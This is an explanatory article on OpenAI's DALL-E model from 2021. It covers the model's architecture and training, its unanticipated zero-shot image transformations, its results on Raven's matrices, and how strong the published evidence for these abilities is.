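# DALL-E (2021) and zero-shot visual tasks: the evidence for unanticipated abilities in large generative models

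## What DALL-E was and how it produced an image

DALL-E is a neural network that produces images from written captions, such as "an armchair in the shape of an avocado". The San Francisco company OpenAI announced it in a blog post, *DALL·E* (2021), on 5 January 2021. OpenAI had trained the model only to continue a caption with a fitting picture, but it could also transform an existing picture on request, for example by redrawing a photographed cat as a sketch. Its developers wrote that they had not expected this. The episode raises the practical question of how well developers can predict what a large model will be able to do. DALL-E transformed existing images with the same machinery it used to make new ones, so judging the episode takes some knowledge of how the model worked.

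### Zero-shot prompting and GPT-3

DALL-E's direct ancestor is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI published in 2020. GPT-3 is autoregressive, which means it produces a sequence one token at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. A token is one symbol from a fixed vocabulary, which for a language model consists mostly of words and pieces of words. People use such a model by giving it a prompt, which is text for it to continue.

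A model performs a task zero-shot when it works from an instruction alone, with no examples in the prompt and no training specific to that task. In OpenAI's example, the prompt contains the English sentence "a person walking his dog in the park" and says that a French translation follows. GPT-3 continues with "un homme qui promène son chien dans le parc". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, compared zero-shot prompting with one-shot prompting, which adds a single worked example, and few-shot prompting, which typically adds 10 to 100. The model's weights stay the same in all three settings.

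GPT-3 could translate zero-shot, with no examples in the prompt, but not very well. On a standard English-to-French test, it scored 25.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Its score rose to 28.3 with one example in the prompt and 32.6 with a larger set. The best system trained specifically for translation scored 45.6.

"No training specific to the task" is also a weaker condition than it may sound. About 7% of GPT-3's training text was in languages other than English. OpenAI had filtered the training text for the earlier GPT-2 to keep only English, but roughly 10 megabytes of French remained, and Brown and colleagues report that GPT-2 could translate between French and English to some degree. They left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognizes a pattern from its training, and the same question applies to DALL-E.

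Computer vision researchers have used "zero-shot" differently. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) write in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* that the term usually meant recognizing object categories absent from the training data, and they extended it to whole datasets on which a model had not trained. The technical paper on DALL-E, *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* by Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021), mixes the uses. Its main experiments are zero-shot because the model drew pictures for captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, without having trained on those captions. Turning a cat into a sketch in response to a caption is zero-shot in GPT-3's sense, which is the sense that matters here.

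### Image GPT

GPT-3 handled only text. In mid-2020 OpenAI also applied the GPT approach to images, with a model called Image GPT. A user could supply half an image and the model would fill in the rest, according to Axios' *Researchers develop AI algorithm that can generate images* (2020).

In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues shrank each image, reduced its colors to a palette of 512, and arranged its pixels in a single sequence, row by row from the top. They then trained a network with GPT-2's design to predict each pixel from the ones before it. Given the top half of an image as a prompt, the model could complete the rest in the same way. The memory that such a network needs grows with the square of the sequence length, so the images were only 32 to 64 pixels on a side.

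Image GPT had no text input, so a user could supply the top of a picture but could not say what the bottom should be. OpenAI's *Image GPT* notes that ordinary text already contains examples of many language tasks, since questions often precede their answers and passages their summaries, whereas a line of pixels has no such labels. DALL-E's training data put a caption before every picture, so a user could supply words and part of an image together, which neither predecessor allowed.

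### Turning an image into tokens

DALL-E has two parts, which OpenAI trained one after the other. The first is a discrete variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. The encoder turns a 256×256-pixel image into a 32×32 grid of tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192. Each token roughly represents an 8×8-pixel patch. The decoder rebuilds the image from the grid.

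A color image of this size consists of 196,608 numbers (256 × 256 × 3), and the grid has 1,024 tokens, a reduction by a factor of 192. Image GPT used 4,096 tokens for its largest images, which had one-sixteenth as many pixels. Compression loses some detail, and DALL-E could not render detail that its tokens did not carry. Ramesh and colleagues show restored images in which the main features remain recognizable, but the texture of a cat's fur, the writing on a storefront and the thin lines of an illustration are distorted or missing.

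The autoencoder was difficult to train because neural networks learn through small adjustments, and a small adjustment to the encoder usually didn't change which of the 8,192 symbols it chose. Ramesh and colleagues therefore let the encoder pass on a blend of symbols at first, then gradually sharpened the blend toward a single choice over the first 150,000 training steps.

### The transformer and what its training rewarded

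The second part is a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3. It has 12 billion parameters (adjustable weights), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The transformer works on a single sequence of up to 256 text tokens for the caption, followed by the 1,024 image tokens, row by row. The text tokens have their own vocabulary of 16,384, and filler tokens pad out short captions.

The network's 64 attention layers determine which earlier tokens can influence the next one. In every layer, each image token can draw on the entire caption but only part of the image. Some layers link it to roughly the last row's worth of tokens, others to the tokens above it in the same column, and the final layer to a neighborhood around it. The column layers connect the lower part of a picture directly to the upper part, which is useful if the lower part is supposed to be a version of the upper.

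Write x for the image in pixels, y for the caption and z for the image tokens. The model splits their joint probability in two:

p(x, y, z) = p(x | y, z) · p(y, z)

The autoencoder's decoder supplies the first factor, the probability of the pixels given the tokens. The transformer supplies the second, and breaks it down further. If t₁ to t₁₂₈₀ are the text and image tokens in order, then

p(y, z) = p(t₁) · p(t₂ | t₁) · p(t₃ | t₁, t₂) · … · p(t₁₂₈₀ | t₁, …, t₁₂₇₉)

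Each factor is a prediction of one token from all the tokens before it. (The layers described above restrict the routes by which earlier image tokens have their effect.) Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens that actually came next receive high probability. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A model that guessed blindly among the 8,192 image tokens would pay 13 bits per token, and one that gave the right token a probability of one half would pay 1 bit. Ramesh and colleagues averaged the penalties separately for text and image and combined them with unequal weights, because they cared mostly about images:

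loss = 1/8 · (average text penalty) + 7/8 · (average image penalty)

"Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation" derives both stages of training from a single mathematical bound on the probability of the image and its caption. One term in the bound rewards accurate reconstruction of the pixels, and the other penalizes a mismatch between the tokens that the encoder produces and those that the transformer predicts. While training the autoencoder, the researchers gave the second term a weight of up to 6.6 instead of the strict bound's 1, because this led the encoder to use more of its vocabulary and reduced the final reconstruction error.

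The loss rewards consistency. If the top half of a photograph shows a ginger cat, a model that continues the ginger fur into the lower half will predict the remaining tokens better, and so will a model that makes good use of the caption. The loss has no term specific to instructions, sketches or preserving a cat's identity, so any ability to transform images had to arise as a by-product of learning to predict tokens.

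DALL-E was trained on 250 million text-image pairs from the internet. These included Conceptual Captions (a public dataset of 3.3 million pairs), pairs from Wikipedia and a filtered part of YFCC100M, a large photo collection. Filters removed pairs whose captions were very short, not in English or mostly boilerplate, and pairs whose images were very wide or very tall. The paper does not report how many images showed the same thing twice, such as a photograph beside a drawing of it, so readers cannot tell how many examples resembling image transformation the data contained.

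Training ran on 1,024 graphics processors for 430,000 updates, each using 1,024 image-caption pairs. That comes to about 440 million pairs, or fewer than two passes through the dataset. Ramesh and colleagues held back about 606,000 images to check for overfitting and saw none, which is evidence against the idea that the model simply memorized its training set.

### Generating and completing an image

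To make an image, DALL-E starts with the caption's tokens. The transformer computes a probability for each of the 8,192 possible first image tokens, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the sequence. They repeat this for each remaining token until the grid is full. The decoder then converts the grid into pixels. Because the tokens are drawn at random, the same caption gives a different picture each time.

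The procedure also works when some of the image tokens come from a real picture. A user can encode a photograph, keep the tokens for its upper part and have the transformer generate the rest, as with Image GPT but guided by a caption. OpenAI noted that the model could regenerate any rectangular region that reaches the bottom-right corner. This restriction exists because each prediction uses only the tokens that came earlier in the sequence. DALL-E therefore could not fill in the top of a picture to match a given bottom.

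### CLIP

OpenAI announced DALL-E alongside a second model, CLIP. According to Dynamically Typed's *DALL·E and CLIP*, this was the first time the company had presented two large pieces of work together. CLIP scores how well an image matches a piece of text and does not produce images itself.

CLIP has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Radford and colleagues trained the two jointly on 400 million pairs of image and text, in batches of 32,768. Within a batch, training pushed the two lists closer together for each true pair and further apart for every mismatched one. The trained model can sort images into categories that a user names. OpenAI's *CLIP* gives the example of separating dogs from cats by checking whether "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat" scores higher for an image. On ImageNet, the best-known test of image classification,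 CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy without using any of the test's 1.28 million labeled training examples.

CLIP filtered DALL-E's output by picking the better images from a large batch. But CLIP was only slightly better than random guessing at judging the distance to the nearest car or counting objects, so a high CLIP score is poor evidence that an image contains the right number of objects.

### What OpenAI released

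The January 2021 blog post let readers replace certain words in a caption with others from a list and see images that OpenAI had already generated. They could not type their own captions or upload pictures. The technical paper followed in February, together with code for the autoencoder. The transformer "is not part of this code release", according to the notes to the code package, OpenAI's *DALL-E*.

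Outside researchers could therefore only compress an image into DALL-E's tokens and restore it. OpenAI did not release the part that connects words to pictures, so outsiders could not run the image transformations on the original model, count the failures or try a different wording. Their only direct evidence about that model was what OpenAI chose to publish.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

OpenAI wrote of the image transformations that it "did not anticipate that this capability would emerge" and had not modified the network or the training procedure to encourage it. Discussions of large models use "emergent" in two senses that are easily confused.

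An ability can be emergent in the sense of being unanticipated, meaning that the developers neither trained for it nor expected it. Whether an ability is unanticipated depends on the developers as much as on the model, since a better-informed or more imaginative team might have predicted it. Radford and colleagues trace the idea of unanticipated abilities to a 2018 paper on a language model trained to write Wikipedia articles, which also learned to transliterate names between languages. The paper calls this an "unexpected side-effect".

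An ability can also be emergent because it is scale-dependent, meaning that smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One example is GPT-3's performance on ANLI, a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Brown and colleagues found that all their models below the full 175 billion parameters scored about 33%, the same as guessing, even with examples in the prompt. The full model closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best existing system on the test's third round. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, applied the idea more broadly and called zero-shot and few-shot behavior "mostly absent" in GPT-2. That seems too strong as a general description, since GPT-2 could translate a little and the average zero-shot score across 42 tests rose steadily with model size.

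Neither sense implies the other. A small model may do something that nobody thought to try, and researchers may correctly forecast that an ability will appear at a certain size. OpenAI used the first sense in its statement about DALL-E, which describes what the team expected and does not compare models. Ramesh and colleagues lean toward the second in their paper's conclusion, where they credit scale with widening the range of abilities that emerge from one model. But all the image transformations in the paper come from the 12-billion-parameter version. In preliminary work, the team had trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters on a much smaller dataset, and the paper does not show what those models did with the same prompts.

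## The image-to-image demonstrations OpenAI published

OpenAI demonstrated DALL-E's image transformations in a January 2021 blog post, where readers could browse sets of them, and in a paper that followed in February. The paper's main text describes one example, in which DALL-E turns a photograph of a cat into a sketch, and an appendix gives six captions.

### From photograph to sketch

The caption was "the exact same cat on the top as a sketch on the bottom". The encoder turned the cat photograph into the usual 32×32 grid of tokens, and Ramesh and colleagues kept only the top 15 rows, which hold 480 tokens. The transformer took the caption and those 480 tokens as its prompt and generated the 544 tokens of the other 17 rows one at a time. The decoder then converted the full grid into a single picture with the photograph above and the drawing below.

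Each row of tokens covers 8 rows of pixels, so the prompt supplied the top 120 rows of the picture and the model generated the other 136. If the two panels divide the picture evenly, the model had to finish the last 8 rows of the photograph before starting on the sketch. It also had little information about the cat. At 13 bits per token, the prompt's 480 image tokens carried at most 6,240 bits, or 780 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text.

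The caption specifies the "exact same cat", but Ramesh and colleagues describe the result as a sketch of "a similar looking cat". For this example they also lowered the sampling temperature, which makes the program pick the most probable tokens more often. They left the temperature at its normal value for nearly all the other samples in the paper. OpenAI had found that lowering it when DALL-E drew pictures containing written words sometimes raised the success rate but made the images simpler and less realistic.

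### Why the photograph goes on top

With the caption padded to 256 tokens, the photograph occupies positions 257 to 736 in the sequence and the new tokens occupy positions 737 to 1,280. To draw the lower panel, the program needs the probability of the new tokens given everything before them:

p(t₇₃₇, …, t₁₂₈₀ | t₁, …, t₇₃₆) = p(t₇₃₇ | t₁, …, t₇₃₆) · … · p(t₁₂₈₀ | t₁, …, t₁₂₇₉)

The right-hand side consists of the last 544 factors of the product that the transformer learned during training. The transformer computes the same factors whenever it makes an image from scratch, and it computes them the same way whether it generated the earlier tokens itself or they came from a photograph. Nobody had to retrain the network or add anything to it.

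The reverse task is much harder. Suppose a user had the bottom 17 rows and wanted a matching top. By the rules of conditional probability,

p(top | caption, bottom) = p(top, bottom | caption) / Σ p(top′, bottom | caption)

where the sum runs over every possible top. There are 8,192⁴⁸⁰ of those, a number with almost 1,900 digits, so no computer could evaluate the sum directly.

With the photograph on top, the model can use all of it before generating the first token of the sketch. A side-by-side layout would have been possible but worse. The program could hold the left half of each row fixed and sample the right half, but the first row of the sketch would then depend only on the first row of the photograph, because the rest of the photograph comes later in the sequence.

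The network's layout also suits some transformations better than others. In a plain copy, each patch in the lower panel matches the patch 16 rows above it in the same column, which is 512 positions earlier in the sequence. Most of the attention layers reach back only 32 positions, but the 16 column layers connect the two patches directly. These layers can also connect matching patches in an upside-down reflection, since flipping a picture top to bottom leaves every patch in its column. They aren't enough for a close-up, because enlarging the cat moves most patches sideways, so information has to pass through several layers of different kinds. Ramesh and colleagues don't report whether close-ups failed more often.

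### Completion as a way to state a task

The sketch caption describes a finished picture with two parts and how they are related, as a web page caption might, rather than giving a command. The image tokens in the prompt supply one part, the photograph of the cat. A completion that fits both the caption and the photograph has to contain a sketch of that cat, so a model that continues pictures well will perform the task. OpenAI compared this to GPT-3, which can translate a sentence when the prompt indicates that a translation follows. In both cases, the user provides the beginning of a document whose natural continuation is the answer.

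Without the caption, the top of a cat photograph would most naturally continue with more of the cat, which is how Image GPT completed pictures. DALL-E's caption therefore had to outweigh strong visual evidence about what should come next. The phrase "exact same" also matters, because a photograph of a tabby above a drawing of a Siamese would satisfy a caption that mentioned only a cat and a sketch.

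A weakness of posing a task this way is that the model samples a probable completion, which may not be correct. If pictures with such captions often show two slightly different cats, then a slightly different cat is a good prediction, even though the task is to sketch the same cat.

The wording of the caption also mattered. Four of the six captions in the paper's appendix follow the pattern of the sketch example. The longer captions for the close-up and the sunglasses first call for a "2 panel image of the exact same cat" and then describe the top and the bottom in separate sentences. Ramesh and colleagues do not explain the change or say how many wordings they tried. OpenAI says in the blog post that DALL-E can perform these tasks "when prompted in the right way", and elsewhere it reports that repeating a caption in different words often made results more consistent. For scenes with several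 objects, it found that rewording a caption without changing its meaning often left no correct images. Getting a sketch may therefore have depended partly on elicitation, the search for a prompt that brings out an ability the model already has.

Later researchers used the same idea with a different type of image generator. Shin, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Text-to-Image Model with Inpainting…*, describe "diptych prompting", in which a reference picture fills the left panel, a text describes both panels, and a model called FLUX fills in the right one. FLUX does not generate images in reading order, so it can use the whole left panel even though the panels sit side by side. Unlike OpenAI's method, diptych prompting adds a network module for filling in missing regions and strengthens the attention from the right panel to the left to preserve fine details.

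### The published transformations

Together, the post and the paper name the following transformations of an animal picture. OpenAI commented on what adding accessories and recoloring the animals require; the other requirements follow from the tasks.

| Transformation | What a correct lower panel requires |
|---|---|
| Sketch | Keeping the animal's shape, pose and markings while replacing photographic texture with lines |
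| Changing the color of the whole image | Shifting every color while keeping shapes and shading |
| Coloring only the animal red or pink | Separating the animal from its background and changing only the animal |
| Grayscale | Removing color everywhere while keeping light and dark |
| Upside-down reflection | Reversing the order of the rows and flipping the content of each patch |
| Extreme close-up | Choosing a part of the animal, enlarging it and inventing detail that the photograph's tokens lack |
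| Sunglasses | Locating the eyes and fitting the glasses to the angle of the head |
| Bow tie | Locating the neck |
| Postage stamp | Shrinking the animal into a picture with a stamp's border |
| Greeting card | Placing the animal's picture on a card |
| Phone case | Fitting the animal's picture to the shape of a product |

Ramesh and colleagues call the stamp, the card and the phone case "style transfer", which is a loose use of the term. It usually means repainting a photograph in the style of an artist such as Monet, but here the cat becomes a picture printed on another object.

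OpenAI said little about how reliable each transformation was. The paper says that image-to-image translation works "to a limited degree of reliability" and calls the ability "rudimentary", but it does not rank the individual tasks. The post describes transformations that change only the animal's color as "less reliable" than the others, but it gives no numbers, so the size of the difference is unclear.

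OpenAI also treated recoloring as evidence that DALL-E can perform segmentation, the computer vision term for separating an object from its surroundings. Changing a cat's color without changing the sofa behind it seems to require telling the two apart. OpenAI concluded that DALL-E is "sometimes capable of segmenting the animal from the background", and the paper similarly suggests a rudimentary form of object segmentation. This is a reasonable reading of a good result, but recoloring is a weak test of segmentation because DALL-E never marks which pixels belong to the cat. It draws a second picture, and might draw a red cat on a similar sofa without having traced the outline of the first cat. Comparing the outline of the red area with the outline of the cat in the photograph would have helped to settle this, but OpenAI did not publish such a comparison.

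The post also included transformations of teapots, and some of the results were visibly wrong. AI Weirdness' *What type of giraffe would you like today?*, a blog post from the following week, describes the images for a red teapot that was supposed to be "intact on the top broken on the bottom". Some of the lower teapots were in pieces or had holes. Others had extra handles or spouts, had turned white in places, or had melted. A light blue teapot that was supposed to become tiny sometimes became several small teapots, and in other images it looked like a slow cooker or a curling stone.

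These failures appeared among images that CLIP had already picked as the best of a larger batch, so the success rate for a single unselected teapot was probably lower still. A teapot with three spouts has the right material and parts in the wrong arrangement. DALL-E evidently carried over something from the original but did not reliably preserve the whole object. Breaking an object may also be harder than sketching it, because a sketch can follow the original patch by patch, while a broken teapot needs a new shape.

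Grayscale conversion and reflection are far easier tasks, and any photo editor can do both perfectly. The Google engineer Dale Markowitz wrote in The Next Web's *Here’s how OpenAI’s magical DALL-E image generator works* (2021) that DALL-E could act "almost like a Photoshop filter". The comparison describes the range of effects better than their precision. A filter computes its output from the original pixels and gives the same result every time, whereas DALL-E generated a new picture at random on each attempt and worked from compressed tokens, so even a correct reflection would lose detail. These two results are interesting only because a model trained to continue captions with pictures could produce them from a description.

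### Earlier systems needed training for each transformation

Before DALL-E, researchers usually trained a system for the particular transformation they wanted. Ramesh and colleagues write that image-to-image translation "previously required custom approaches", citing the 2017 work that introduced the pix2pix system.

Pix2pix learns from matched pairs, such as an aerial photograph and a map of the same streets. One network generates an output image from the input, while a second learns to distinguish real pairs from pairs containing a generated image. The second network's output determines the penalty used to train the first, so researchers do not need to devise a new measure of quality for every task. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), an overview of the field, reports that pix2pix got good results in labeling the regions of a scene, making maps from aerial photographs and coloring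 black-and-white images, tasks that had previously needed "separate machinery".

Pix2pix was therefore a step toward generality. Researchers could use one design for many transformations, but they still had to collect matched pairs of images and train a new copy of the network for each transformation. CycleGAN, also from 2017, removed the need for matched pairs, so a researcher could train it on a set of photographs and a separate set of paintings. It learns to translate an image into another style and back, and training penalizes it if the round trip changes the original. But each trained CycleGAN could still only make the kind of transformation it was trained for, so one trained on photographs and Monet paintings could not add sunglasses to a picture of a cat.

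DALL-E's developers could switch from producing a sketch to producing a postage stamp by changing a few words of the caption, whereas users of earlier systems chose a task by choosing training data. This changes how people can use a model, even if the resulting images are poor.

The contrast does not show which system is better, however, because OpenAI did not run pix2pix or any other translation system on the same photographs. The published tasks also differ from those in the overview. Pix2pix colored black-and-white images, which requires inferring information missing from the input, while OpenAI showed the easier conversion from color to grayscale. Pix2pix also produced labeled maps of the regions in a scene, while OpenAI inferred that DALL-E could separate regions because it had recolored a cat.

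### What OpenAI had not anticipated

OpenAI wrote that it "did not anticipate" the transformations and had not changed the network or its training to encourage them. Outsiders can check the claim about the network and training more easily than the claim about what the team expected.

The paper supports the statement by Ramesh and colleagues. The loss measures how well the model predicts tokens, and the training data filters apply to captions and image proportions. The team did not add the column layers for this purpose either, since it took the arrangement of attention layers, apart from the final one, from a 2019 design. The statement leaves open whether the training data contained suitable examples that the team included unintentionally.

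The claim about expectations is harder to assess because neither the post nor the paper includes predictions written before training. There is no particular reason to doubt the developers' later account, but its scope is unclear. OpenAI can hardly have been surprised that DALL-E could complete a partial image, since Image GPT had done so and the post presents this ability as a direct result of the training procedure. The surprise must have been that a caption could make the completion a transformed copy of what was already there. The paper also applies the claim more widely, introducing its whole discussion of qualitative results, including a tapir made of an accordion and a hedgehog in a Christmas sweater, with the statement that the model generalized in ways the team "did not originally anticipate".

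Markowitz found the results "amazing, but not wholly unexpected". She argued that very large networks trained on unlabeled internet data had already turned out to do many things nobody had designed them to do. Her view is compatible with OpenAI's statement, because someone could have expected DALL-E to have unplanned abilities of some kind without guessing that one of them would be drawing sunglasses on a photographed cat. The difference matters a good deal for predicting what a model will do, because developers who only expect surprises in general do not know which abilities to test.

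The transformations led OpenAI to also test DALL-E on Raven's matrices, a visual IQ test whose answers could be scored.

### The strength of the evidence

The transformation examples resemble case reports in medicine. A doctor's report of one patient's unusual recovery can establish that such a recovery happens, but not how often, or whether the treatment caused it. Likewise, OpenAI's pictures show that DALL-E could sometimes transform an image from a description, but not how often. A few clear examples are a sensible first report of an ability that nobody had expected.

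DALL-E could draw close-ups and many artistic styles from captions alone, so it might have produced a generic cat on a postage stamp without using the photograph. A reflection is stronger evidence that it used the photograph, because the lower panel has to reproduce a particular picture, including its background. OpenAI could have measured the photograph's contribution by generating lower panels with and without it and asking people to match the results to the original cat.

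The largest gap is the missing success rate. Ramesh and colleagues had workers compare 1,000 pairs of images from DALL-E and an earlier system for ordinary captions, but they reported no score of any kind for transformations. At least two transformations, grayscale conversion and reflection, would have been easy to grade automatically. A computer can produce the correct result for any photograph, so the team could have measured DALL-E's error on thousands of them. Readers also cannot estimate the success rate by counting the good images, because the published ones had been selected.

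The examples also don't show why the ability arose. Web pages often show a photograph beside a drawing of the same subject, or an object before and after some change. The model could have learned the two-panel format directly if it was trained on many such pictures, or it might have combined separate skills in copying, drawing and following a description of a layout if it was trained on few. Either process could have produced OpenAI's sketch of the cat.

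## The tests OpenAI scored

OpenAI published no scores for the image transformations. It tested DALL-E on Raven's progressive matrices, a set of visual puzzles, and compared the pictures DALL-E drew from captions with those from earlier systems.

### Raven's progressive matrices

A Raven's matrix is a grid of figures that follows an unstated rule, with the lower right figure missing. The test taker chooses the missing figure from six or eight options. John C. Raven and Lionel Penrose developed the first version in 1936. Psychologists use the test to measure general intelligence without relying on language. The standard version has 60 puzzles in five sets of 12, labeled A to E, which generally get harder.

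A simple matrix might look like this:

| First column | Second column | Third column |
|---|---|---|
| ● | ●● | ●●● |
| ■ | ■■ | ■■■ |
| ▲ | ▲▲ | ? |

The shape changes from row to row and the number changes from column to column, so the answer is three triangles. Copying an adjacent cell does not work, because the cell to the left has too few triangles and the cell above has the wrong shape.

Some harder puzzles involve permutations. Each row might contain a circle, a square and a triangle in a different order, and the solver has to work out which shape the last row lacks. Others involve Boolean operations, which combine the first two cells of a row to produce the third. A vertical line and a horizontal line might form a cross, or the third cell might keep only the lines that appear in exactly one of the other two.

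### How DALL-E filled in the corner

DALL-E had to draw the missing figure in the lower right corner of the grid, as Markowitz explained in The Next Web. This position suited DALL-E because it generates pictures from top to bottom. *Diverse capability and scaling of diffusion and auto-regressive models* (2024), a study of models trained on similar puzzles, describes filling in the missing panel as sampling from a conditional probability. DALL-E completed a photograph in the same way.

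If a three-by-three matrix fills the whole picture, the missing cell covers about an 11×11 block of the 32×32 grid of image tokens. The program keeps the other 903 tokens fixed and generates the 121 missing ones in order.

Each new token can depend only on earlier ones, so the model has less information than a person. In the sketch example, the whole photograph came before the first new token. In the matrix above, 210 of the known tokens come after the first missing one, and they make up most of the two cells to the left of the gap. This does little harm because the model has each slice of the neighboring triangles by the time it draws the same slice of the answer. It would matter more if the answer were the neighboring cell turned upside down, because the top of the answer would then depend on the bottom of the neighbor, which comes later in the sequence.

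### Results by set

OpenAI reported that DALL-E often solved the puzzles in sets B and C, which require extending a simple pattern or using elementary geometry. It sometimes solved those in set D, which involve permutations and Boolean operations, and got "almost none" of set E right.

In the archived text of its post, OpenAI gives these results only in words. It does not state how many puzzles DALL-E solved in any set, how the program sampled the completions, or how anyone decided which ones were correct. "Often" could therefore refer to the share of puzzles that DALL-E solved or to the share of attempts that succeeded. If the judges accepted only close matches, even a modest success rate would be impressive, because a random drawing will almost never match the correct figure, whereas a random guess among eight options will be right one time in eight. With 12 puzzles in a set, a single lucky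 completion would change the score by about 8 percentage points.

An earlier experiment helps in interpreting the results. In *Modeling Gestalt Visual Reasoning on the Raven's Progressive Matrices Intelligence Test*, Hua and Kunda (2019) used a network that fills in missing parts of photographs. They trained it on ImageNet photographs of objects and on nothing resembling a Raven's puzzle. The network filled in each puzzle's missing cell, and a program chose the answer option whose features were closest to the result. On the children's version of the test, it got 27 of 36 puzzles right, about the average for a nine-year-old. Guessing would average 6, and the same network averaged about 8 before any training. The score of 27 is somewhat inflated because Hua and Kunda picked the point in training at which the network did best on the test.

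A much smaller image-completion model from 2019 had already solved many of the easier puzzles, including 7 of the 12 in set B, more than a year before DALL-E. Someone who knew of this result could reasonably have predicted that DALL-E would solve some of them too. Set C is more interesting because the smaller model performed about as well as guessing there, while DALL-E was often right.

On set E, by contrast, the 2019 network did surprisingly well and DALL-E failed almost completely. The answer options may explain the difference. Hua and Kunda found that on some of the difficult set E puzzles, their network drew what looked like a poor guess, but the program still chose the correct option. If DALL-E received credit only for a recognizable drawing of the answer, it faced a harder task.

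### Pattern completion and reasoning

Psychologists distinguish two ways of solving these puzzles. In the analytic approach, a person works out a rule, such as "the bottom is a reflection of the top", and applies it. In the Gestalt approach, the person just sees what belongs in the gap, much as people see a whole key when something covers its middle. Hua and Kunda built their system to model the Gestalt approach, and its score shows how well a solver can do on the easier puzzles by completing images.

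DALL-E's success on set B is therefore weak evidence that it reasoned about rules. Its occasional success on set D is better evidence, because extending a texture or copying a neighbor will not usually produce the result of a Boolean operation. A system that draws its answer could also be reasoning. Kunda (2020), in *AI visual imagery and a case study*, uses tests like Raven's to examine which problems an AI system could solve by operating on images. But OpenAI tested only the finished drawings, which can be correct for several reasons. The same difficulty remains with newer systems. Li (2025), in *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices*, writes that it is still unclear whether AI models solve these puzzles by reasoning or by using statistical shortcuts.

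### The inverted puzzles

OpenAI also tested DALL-E on the same puzzles with their colors inverted, so that a black figure on white became a white figure on black. DALL-E generally did worse on the inverted versions. OpenAI assumed that a person would find them no harder, and concluded that the model's abilities "may be brittle in unexpected ways".

Inverting the colors was the most informative part of the test, because it changes how every figure looks without changing the rule. If DALL-E had worked out rules that did not depend on appearance, and could draw equally well in both color schemes, its score should have stayed about the same. Its score dropped, so at least one of those conditions failed.

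It may have been the second. The encoder probably uses different tokens for a white line on black than for a black line on white, and diagrams on a white background are likely to be much more common online, so the transformer would have been trained on fewer inverted ones. In a CNN story carried by KTVZ, the computer scientist Mark Riedl describes trying a caption about a shrimp in pajamas flying a kite, which he expected to be far from the training data. The images were fuzzier than those of a radish in a tutu walking a dog. This is a single anecdote, but it fits the idea that DALL-E drew familiar things better.

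The autoencoder may also have distorted the inverted figures before the transformer received them. OpenAI released the autoencoder, so outside researchers could have checked this by compressing and restoring both versions of each puzzle and comparing the distortion. If the inverted versions had been noticeably more distorted, some of the drop in performance would have been due to the autoencoder rather than to poor reasoning.

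Systems trained on matrix puzzles had already shown a similar sensitivity to color. In 2018, DeepMind's systems answered 75% of puzzles correctly when training and testing involved the same abstract factors, but they did very poorly when trained on dark objects and tested on light ones (World Economic Forum, 2018). Unlike those systems, DALL-E had not been deliberately trained on such puzzles.

### Whether DALL-E had seen the puzzles

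Some of the puzzles could have been among DALL-E's 250 million training images. People have been taking the test since the 1930s, and websites offer practice puzzles with the same kinds of rules. Psychologists try to keep the real puzzles private, and Hua and Kunda printed only similar examples to protect the test. Ramesh and colleagues do not mention Raven's matrices in their paper, and the duplicate check they describe covers only the images used in the caption tests.

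Having seen a Raven's matrix in training would not necessarily have helped DALL-E solve it, because most pictures of these puzzles leave the missing corner blank, and a model that reproduced one from memory would leave it blank too. Pictures of the solved puzzles, or of many practice puzzles with their answers filled in, would be a more serious problem.

The inverted puzzles do not show whether DALL-E had memorized the answers either. A model that had memorized the originals would do worse on inverted copies, but so would a model that had never seen the test and was bad at white figures on black. New puzzles with the same rules and ordinary colors would have helped distinguish the two explanations. If DALL-E had solved them as often as the originals, memorized answers could not have accounted for its score.

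### Pictures from captions: the human comparison

OpenAI's other tests, for which it published scores, measured how well DALL-E illustrated a caption. For each of 1,000 captions from the MS-COCO dataset, Ramesh and colleagues paired a picture from DALL-E with one from DF-GAN, an earlier system trained on that dataset. Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged which picture in each pair was more realistic and which better matched the caption. On the second question, they could also answer that neither matched. The researchers discarded the answers of one worker who often disagreed with the others and had submitted many answers in under four seconds each.

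The majority judged DALL-E's picture more realistic in 90.0% of pairs and a better match for the caption in 93.3%. Majority votes make a preference look stronger than it is among individuals. If each worker had independently chosen DALL-E's picture 75% of the time, DALL-E would still have won the majority in about 90% of pairs. A distorted picture could also win if its rival was more distorted. Each DALL-E picture was the one CLIP ranked highest out of 512, so the comparison tested the two models together.

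Even so, this evidence is much firmer than the transformation examples. The researchers used a fixed list of captions, outside judges and a named competitor, and the margin is far too large to be sampling error.

### Automatic scores on photographs and birds

Ramesh and colleagues also used automatic measures of image quality, mainly the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. To compute it, a program passes real and generated images through a network trained to classify photographs, and records a list of features for each image. It then compares the two collections:

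FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the real and generated images, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower score means the two sets of images are more alike. FID doesn't take captions into account, so a system's score would be the same even if it matched every picture with the wrong caption.

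On 30,000 MS-COCO captions, DALL-E's FID was within 2 points of the best earlier system's, although DALL-E had not trained on the dataset's captions. The researchers suspected that compression was hurting its score, since its tokens lose fine detail, so they slightly blurred the real and generated images and recomputed the scores. DALL-E then had the best FID by about 6 points, and its lead tended to grow with more blur. This supports their explanation that DALL-E got the overall composition right and the fine texture wrong. It does not show that DALL-E was better on sharp images, because blurring removes the detail that it handled badly.

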